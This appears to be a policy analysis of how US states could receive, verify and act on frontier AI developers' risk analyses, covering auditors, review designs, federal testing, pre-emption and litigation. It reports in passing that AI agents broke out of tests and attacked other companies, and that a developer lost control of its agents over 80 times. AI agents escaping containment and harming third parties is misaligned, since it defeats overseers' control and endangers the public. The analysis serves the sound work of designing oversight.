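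Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues that OpenAI's agreements with assessors provide much less, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

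Von Arx's criticism matters because employees can tell an assessor about problems that nobody thought to look for, but they will do so only if they feel safe. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A state that wants evaluators inside a company should give them a legal right to speak privately with any employee who works on the model.

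The assessors plan to examine mainly misconduct by the models themselves, which would leave most of a filing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and critical infrastructure unchecked. For example, an evaluator could do that work perfectly without learning whether the model helps a novice make a virus.

### What does the law require so far?

Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a related California bill, lists what the Illinois auditor must report:

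- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act;
- any material departures from it, the reasons for them, and recommended improvements;
- an assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- who took part, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor manages such conflicts.

The lead auditor must sign the audit report. According to National Law Review, auditors get access to all reasonably necessary material, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general receive the full reports, and the public sees redacted summaries. Audits are yearly, so a model could be on the market for months before an auditor examines how its developer tested it.

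California considered a similar duty but dropped it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits, with results sent to the attorney general. Legislators have instead started by deciding who is qualified to do audits. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. He then ordered the Government Operations Agency to publish the application requirements and criteria for verifiers by May 1, 2027, and to finish key work on the registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable.

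Neither California law appears to require a frontier developer to hire anyone. As drafted in July 2026, SB 813 created two tiers of standards. The *minimum compliance standard* addressed whether a system met state law, and the *advanced safety standard* addressed whether it substantially exceeded those requirements and reflected emerging best practice. Supporters described the scheme as voluntary, and the draft said that ignoring a standard would not in itself make a company liable. The draft is only a partial guide to the enacted law, because the draft gave the work to a commission under a different agency.

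The expert recommendations of November 2026 would make outside checks compulsory. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and independent testing should cover training, development and deployment. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill, CalMatters reports. It would also consider assigning verifiers to evaluations itself, instead of letting AI companies choose their own verifiers. Verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

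Unredacted findings would close a large gap in the current law by giving the state an outsider's evidence about a model along with the developer's own summary. But the recommendations have no legal force. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said in late November his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Wiblin supports the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* but stresses that people will have to fight for it.

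### Is the developer compliant, or is the model safe?

An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own framework without learning whether its model is safe. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the Illinois law. He told WTOP that if a framework promises four steps, an evaluator might confirm that the company took all four, but the model could still be risky to release.

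Suppose a company's framework commits it to giving each new model 50 hacking tasks, allowing one hour for each, and releasing the model only if it completes fewer than 20 per cent. A model completes 15 per cent, and the company releases it. An auditor checks the logs, confirms the score and reports full compliance. With eight hours per task, the model would have completed 60 per cent, but the auditor's report is still correct because the law didn't require the auditor to assess whether one hour was enough.

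Conversely, a company with a harmless model might fail its audit because it published a required update two months late. A reader therefore learns little about how dangerous a model is from an audit summary that contains only "compliant" or "not compliant".

Compliance audits are still useful, because a safety assessment is worthless if the company never ran the tests it describes. Illinois auditors will also examine internal controls, and could find, for example, that nobody had the authority to stop a release. But a verifier can't learn whether a model is safe without access to the model, freedom to choose some of the tests, and permission to say that the company's framework is too weak.

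The advanced tier in the July draft of SB 813 comes closer to this. A verifier would have assessed whether a model's level of risk was appropriate, given its foreseeable misuse and the severity and likelihood of the harm. But developers would have had little reason to volunteer models that might fail, even though assessing those models would be most useful.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

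The June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows the limits of testing under an agreement with the developer. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

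AI companies can put pressure on evaluators without threatening them. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan observes that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. An evaluator that gets half its income from one developer risks losing that income whenever it writes a harsh report.

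Ninia Linero of the technology trade group TechNet told Illinois legislators in May 2026 that the bill would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. TechNet and three other trade groups have also said that the AI auditing profession is virtually non-existent. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but no comparably settled standards exist for testing frontier AI.

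TechNet is right that the standards are missing, though Illinois asks auditors to assess mostly compliance, which is less subjective than safety. An auditor can check as a matter of fact whether a company ran a promised test, but needs judgement to decide whether its internal controls are adequate, and much more judgement to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. TechNet's objection is therefore stronger against the safety assessments that Wisor wants. But TechNet also opposed SB 813, which was meant to create standards, because a separate California definition would add to a patchwork of state rules. Its preferred solution depends on Congress, where a discussion draft from June 2026 would have a federal centre license verifiers and require two audits a year.

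A state could meet much of the objection by separating facts from judgements. A verifier might report that the model completed 12 of 40 attacks, given eight hours for each, or that the developer tested it with weaker tools than its customers have. The verifier could also say whether the testers tried hard enough, and give reasons that another expert can challenge. A public body should decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable, because that means weighing the public's safety against the model's benefits, which takes more than technical expertise.

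Having the state assign evaluations would deal more directly with the pressure Saurous described, because a verifier that wrote a harsh report about one company would not lose its next job. The fee could still create pressure if the company negotiated it, so the state should set it or collect payments into a common fund. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic's plan would also let evaluators publish their concerns, apart from confidential information. But the developer would still engage the evaluator, so the plan would only partly remove the evaluator's incentive to stay on good terms with the developer.

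Having the state assign verifiers also has drawbacks. An unfamiliar evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems, and a state could end up favouring verifiers who never cause it political trouble. Choosing at random among qualified verifiers could limit that favouritism. But the pool of experts is small, and they move between AI companies and government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves spread expertise, but a state should require verifiers to disclose recent and planned jobs with the companies they assess, and bar individuals from evaluating a recent employer.

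## What could a state do with an analysis it has received?

A state agency that has a developer's analysis, and perhaps an outside verifier's findings, could store the documents in case of an accident, or it could block the AI model's release until officials approve it. Stronger powers require more staff, time and legal authority. None of the three states with frontier AI laws has given an agency the power to block a release.

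### Four designs

State insurance departments use two main systems for reviewing prices. Under *file and use*, an insurer sends the department its new prices and can then start charging them, although the department may object later. Under *prior approval*, the insurer can't charge new prices until the department approves them. California has required prior approval for most home and car insurance since voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988.

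A state could handle AI analyses in either way or choose something in between. The staffing and delays in this table are only illustrations.

| Design | What the state does | Staff | Delay to the release | Law it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing only | Stores the analysis and consults it later | A records officer and a lawyer | None | A duty to file; protection from public records requests |
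| Completeness check | Confirms that every required part is there | Two or three reviewers with a checklist | About a week | A list of required contents; power to reject an incomplete filing |
| Timed review | Examines the reasoning and evidence, and may object before a deadline | Specialists in all three domains, plus outside verifiers | About 30 days | Grounds for objecting; a deadline; a right of appeal |
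| Approval before release | Decides whether the release may go ahead | The same specialists, plus staff for hearings | Until the state decides | A licensing power; a standard for acceptable risk |

File and use works fairly well in insurance because a department can correct most mistakes. If an insurer overcharges customers for three months, the department can order lower prices and may be able to order refunds. An AI developer can't take back model weights that people have downloaded, and a refund wouldn't make up for an epidemic. Objecting after release would therefore do much less good for AI than for insurance.

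With **filing only**, a state would still have a record it lacks now. After an incident, officials could see what the developer had expected and which safeguards it had relied on. They could also check how accurate its forecasts were. But a filing that nobody reads can't prevent a bad release, and developers would soon notice if nobody ever asked about their filings.

**A completeness check** is the easiest way to stop developers from filing only a few general paragraphs. It would catch an analysis that had no baseline or left out one of the three domains. It would not catch weak elicitation, because a filing can describe every test in detail even if all the tests were too easy.

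**Timed review and approval** differ mainly in what happens when the agency does nothing. Suppose an agency has eight reviewers, and a thorough review takes four of them a month. The agency can then examine two analyses a month, but developers send three. Under timed review, 12 of the year's 36 models would be released without a proper examination. Under approval, all 36 would be examined eventually, but 12 would still be waiting at the end of the year, a backlog of six months. An understaffed agency would therefore let some dangerous models through under timed review and delay many harmless ones under approval.

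Insurance law often blurs this difference, because many prior-approval laws treat a filing as approved if the insurance department misses a deadline. In California the deadline is 60 days, although insurers often agree to extend it.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) sets out what a fair timed review by the federal government would need, and the same conditions apply equally to a state. A developer should be able to predict whether its model will face review. The review should have a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Officials should give written reasons, allow an appeal, and choose from a fixed list of outcomes that includes release with conditions, limited deployment, and a short delay for more evidence. These intermediate outcomes matter because an agency that can only allow or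 forbid a release will rarely dare to forbid one. If a biology filter looked weak, for example, the agency could let vetted laboratories use the model while the developer improved the filter.

A developer could use up the agency's review time by answering questions slowly. The review period should therefore pause while the agency waits for an answer, with a limit on the number of pauses so that officials can't extend the review forever.

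A proposed California ballot initiative would have created a seven-member commission and required companies to notify it before expanding an AI system's capabilities, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). The California Legislative Analyst's Office explains that the commission could have delayed an expansion in limited circumstances and issued or revoked yearly safety certificates, and that fees from the companies would have paid for its work. The measure isn't law, but it shows how a state could combine a licence for the company with a timed review of each major change.

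A state with no existing review system would do best to check every filing for completeness and reserve timed review for models whose tests can't rule out a dangerous capability. If the state misses the review deadline, the release should normally go ahead, but a release of weights should be blocked because the state would have no second chance to object.

### How much would a 30-day review cost a developer?

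Epoch AI found that models have stayed at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. Thirty days is about 60 per cent of that time, so a developer could reasonably say that a 30-day review would use up most of its lead.

A 30-day review would shorten a company's lead over rivals that don't have to wait. Suppose one company finishes a model 49 days before a rival finishes a better one. If both wait 30 days, the first company still leads for 49 days, but if only the first company waits, it leads for 19. Rivals that escape the review include companies below the revenue threshold and foreign developers that post their weights online. Models with downloadable weights trail the leaders by several months, so few of them would overtake a leading model during a 30-day review.

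Delay has a downside for the public too, since defenders also have to wait for a model that can find flaws in their software. A state could limit this downside by letting vetted defenders use the model during the review. It could also accept most of the filing before the developer finishes its last tests, though the reviewers would need to see any results that changed.

Developers have already experienced delays of this length. De Mooy reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the federal government, released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for two weeks, and that a federal export control order shut down Anthropic's leading models for 19 days. Both companies released more capable models within months. This suggests that a company can withstand a delay of a few weeks, though a delay before every release might do more harm.

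### California's proposed powers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. He changed his mind after AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On September 18, 2026, he gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. According to Random Lengths News, the ideas he asked them to consider included having independent organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already prepare, and placing verifiers inside the companies.

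The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes further than state standards and licensed verifiers. It proposes letting officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, UA.News reports. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

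A risk analysis already on file would make such an order much easier to use well. During an emergency, officials would need to know who can switch the model off, whether thieves could keep running a stolen copy elsewhere, and which hospitals or utilities would lose a service they depend on. De Mooy notes that the shutdown of Anthropic's models reached customers without warning. Officials who had read a good infrastructure analysis might cut off the model's internet access for most users while leaving a hospital's connection in place.

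The shutdown power could not replace a review before release, though. An analysis might include a forecast that a model will cause a billion-dollar cyberattack about once every 17 years. Many people would consider that risk unacceptable, but few judges would call it imminent. To act on such a forecast, a state would need other grounds, for example that the developer's evidence doesn't support its claim that the risk is low. An agency could judge the evidence without deciding how much risk society should accept.

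The report also recommends several changes that would improve the information a state receives:

- companies would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of 15 days;
- protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees;
- developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development;
- the state could limit the use of AI systems to design their successors.

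All of this is advice until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters that he would move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He didn't promise a review before release in that statement, and the summary from the Governor of California doesn't propose that officials approve each model.

Two think-tank reports that favour disclosure help explain why legislators might hesitate to go further. AEI argues that compulsory transparency already holds developers to their safety commitments. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) is more open to new powers, and calls California's law a first step that "will not, and should not" be the last. It calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents, and notes that many governments will want confidence in a model's testing before allowing its deployment. AEI's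 concern about rules going out of date applies more to an approval system with fixed technical limits than to a review of whether the developer's own argument holds up, because that question doesn't change with each new model.

### What could a state get from the federal review?

The federal government also examines some models before release, although no law requires developers to cooperate. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the National Security Agency and CISA to develop a classified process for identifying models with advanced cyber capabilities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The government invites the developers of those models to give it up to 30 days of access before release. The order forbids a compulsory licence or clearance.

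De Mooy doubts that the arrangement is as voluntary as it sounds, because companies have probably calculated that refusing would be worse for them than agreeing. The White House intends to keep the framework secret. When she wrote in August, the government had not published its criteria or explained when the 30 days begin and what happens when they end. About 100 organisations had early access to models, and nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen the organisations.

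The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs a separate, unclassified testing programme. Its voluntary agreements with developers cover tests for cybersecurity, biosecurity, critical infrastructure and chemical weapons risks, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. These tests match a three-part state filing much better than the classified process does, because that process selects models only for their cyber capabilities. But a few days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

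A state can't compel federal agencies to hand over classified results. Some state security officials hold federal clearances, but a clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to see a particular document. A state could get more by asking the developer:

- whether it gave federal testers access, and for how long;
- which version they tested, and whether its safeguards were on;
- what changes or conditions the government requested, as far as the developer may say;
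- any unclassified findings that its agreement allows it to share.

The state should give little weight to a bare statement that a model "completed federal review". The government doesn't publish a passing standard, so the statement shows only that a review took place. The statement would be even less informative about biological risk if the review covered only hacking.

The federal review could still help with timing. A developer that gives federal testers 30 days of access could send its analysis to the state the day that access begins, so that the two reviews run at the same time without adding delay. The June order also directs CISA to make cyber defence services more available to state and local governments, rural hospitals and utilities. Those services could help a state act on an infrastructure analysis even if it never learned what the federal testers found.

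### Do the agencies have the staff and the secrecy?

The three states have assigned the filings to agencies with different expertise. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates disaster response but doesn't normally judge scientific evidence. New York's Department of Financial Services reviews insurers' prices and enforces cybersecurity rules on banks, so its experience is more relevant, but it has no special knowledge of biology. The Illinois agency oversees radiation safety and monitors the state's nuclear plants. None of them could examine all three parts of an analysis thoroughly without hiring specialists or paying outside experts.

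The cost of reviewing the analyses is manageable. The agency with eight reviewers would need 12 to keep up with three analyses a month. At $300,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $3.6 million a year. Split equally among five large developers, that is $720,000 each, or about 0.14 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the laws count as large. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Hiring reviewers would be harder than funding them, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more.

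A state should decide how to keep filings confidential before the first one arrives. California's exemption from public records requests covers incident reports, whistleblower reports and assessments of risk from internal use, but not a full analysis of what customers could do with a model. Unless legislators extended the exemption, a developer would have to rely on general protections for trade secrets and security, which might not cover its filing, so its lawyers would probably tell it to write as little as possible.

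An exemption from disclosure doesn't protect files from hackers, and an archive of the weaknesses in every leading model would be an attractive target. The agency could keep only the main document and examine transcripts and jailbreaks at the developer's offices, as Florida's experts do when they review hurricane models. It should also record who opens each file.

Three states reviewing the same model separately would waste the time of scarce experts. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that New York could share developers' safety reports with other states, because its AI office belongs to a financial regulator and financial regulators already have a platform for exchanging confidential material. One state could then examine biological risks while another examined risks to infrastructure, and a state with no AI law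 of its own could learn about a danger to its residents.

Sharing reports would increase the risk of a leak with each added recipient. New York would also need assurance that a recipient's public records law protected the material, and it can't share full analyses until a law or rule requires developers to send them.

The response to the Hugging Face breach shows why other states would want access. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reported that a coalition of attorneys general had demanded more information from the company. The office wrote that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, although the company was only testing it. Officials who could read a shared report would be less likely to mistake a failed test for a failed product, which would require a different remedy.

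### Could Congress override the states?

Federal *pre-emption*, in which federal law displaces state law, is the largest threat to any of these designs. An executive order can't pre-empt state law by itself. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the order doesn't pre-empt them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt them, saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

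In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill among federal lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of a catastrophe, which the draft defines much as California's law does. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that even then the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, and no other federal agency could halt a model independently.

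The draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would probably override most of the current laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a new duty to file risk analyses would be hard to defend. A state might argue that a confidential filing isn't a public disclosure, but relying on the word "public" would be a large legal risk.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* says the draft didn't come close to that standard. It quotes a reply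 from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal policy team. Cimino says that pre-emption should be narrow, and that the company will revise the draft to make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

Requiring a judge's order makes it harder for a president to punish a company for political reasons. The standard for getting an order is a bigger problem than the requirement itself. A judge who has to find an imminent catastrophe could rarely act on a forecast, however well a developer or state had prepared it, yet objecting to a release is most useful before anyone can point to an imminent attack.

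The FRONTIER Act would let the federal government halt the deployment of dangerous models, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. It would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and this ban would probably cover required risk analyses. On November 19, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, instead proposed *floor pre-emption*, under which federal law would set a minimum and states could demand more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Courts would then have to decide when a state law is "more protective", which would be difficult if a state reviewed every analysis but required less public disclosure than federal law.

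The November elections made Congress less likely to pass a weak law that overrides state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump can still veto a bill that he thinks leaves the states too much power, so Congress may pass nothing.

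Supporters of a single national standard worry about cost and confusion. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that New York's law adds friction even though it resembles California's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) replies that New York deliberately matched California's requirements. So far Carnegie has the better case on the main duties, since the three statutes share most of their definitions. That would change if states reviewed models before release, because three states with three deadlines could give a developer three different answers about the same model, and the developer would in practice have to obey the strictest. States that want reviews should therefore agree on a common form and accept each other's findings where they can.

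Others doubt that Congress could keep up. At a December panel, Republican Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a proposal to freeze state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and those include most of the risks in these analyses.

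### What does the Constitution allow?

Even if Congress does nothing, a developer could challenge a state's review as a violation of the Constitution's commerce clause. Courts read the clause as forbidding states to discriminate against businesses from other states, or to burden trade between states far more than the local benefits justify. A frontier AI rule that treats companies alike wherever they are based should pass the discrimination test. The result of the burden test is harder to predict, because companies usually release a model across the country at once, so a hold in Illinois could delay access for customers in Texas.

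In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork came from farms elsewhere. The decision gives states some support for regulating AI models developed elsewhere. A state could strengthen its position by reviewing only models offered to its own residents. Filing rules would be the easiest to defend and compulsory approval the hardest, because it burdens out-of-state customers most.

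Developers could also argue that a required analysis is *compelled speech*, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain facts about its product, and much less tolerant of rules that make it express opinions. The closest precedent is *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked a California rule requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court did so even though the state would have kept those assessments confidential. It objected to making companies judge which speech was harmful, and suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

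Most of an AI risk analysis seems to fall on the safer side of that line. The number of simulated attacks a model completed is a fact, and a statement that the model can help with a break-in is not a controversial opinion. A developer's judgement that the remaining risk is "acceptable" is closer to opinion. A cautious legislature would require the test results, methods and assumptions, and ask the developer to explain its decision without dictating its conclusion.

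Requiring approval before release could conflict with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech. If judges extended that to model weights, a developer could challenge an approval requirement as a *prior restraint*, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts almost never allow. Weights are long lists of numbers that people can't read, so the comparison with source code is arguable, and no ruling has settled it. A state could reduce the legal risk by regulating the service a company sells instead of the publication of weights, but it would then lose control over publication, where a mistake would be most serious.

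### Suing after the harm

A state that can't review a model in advance can still sue afterwards. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to run dangerous models in a flawed test environment.

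The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition, general legal claims much older than AI. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations.

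General laws of this kind would probably survive federal pre-emption better than a filing requirement, so a state that lost its AI statute could still sue under them. The FRONTIER Act would preserve them, and the White House has said that states should keep enforcing general laws against fraud and harm to consumers.

But the case also shows how little a state may know when it starts. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state says the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen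 redacted messages (The Vanguard, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). If that is accurate, four months after the breach the state still lacked details that a containment plan and prompt incident reports could have given it within days.

A filing made in advance would also change what the state has to prove. If OpenAI had filed a containment plan before the breach, Bonta would have a dated statement to compare with the company's later decisions. But a company that expects prosecutors to quote its analysis in court has a reason to leave out its doubts, which are what a reviewer most needs to read. A legislature could reduce that incentive by providing that an honest statement of uncertainty is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing, while keeping full penalties for false statements and for omitting known dangers.
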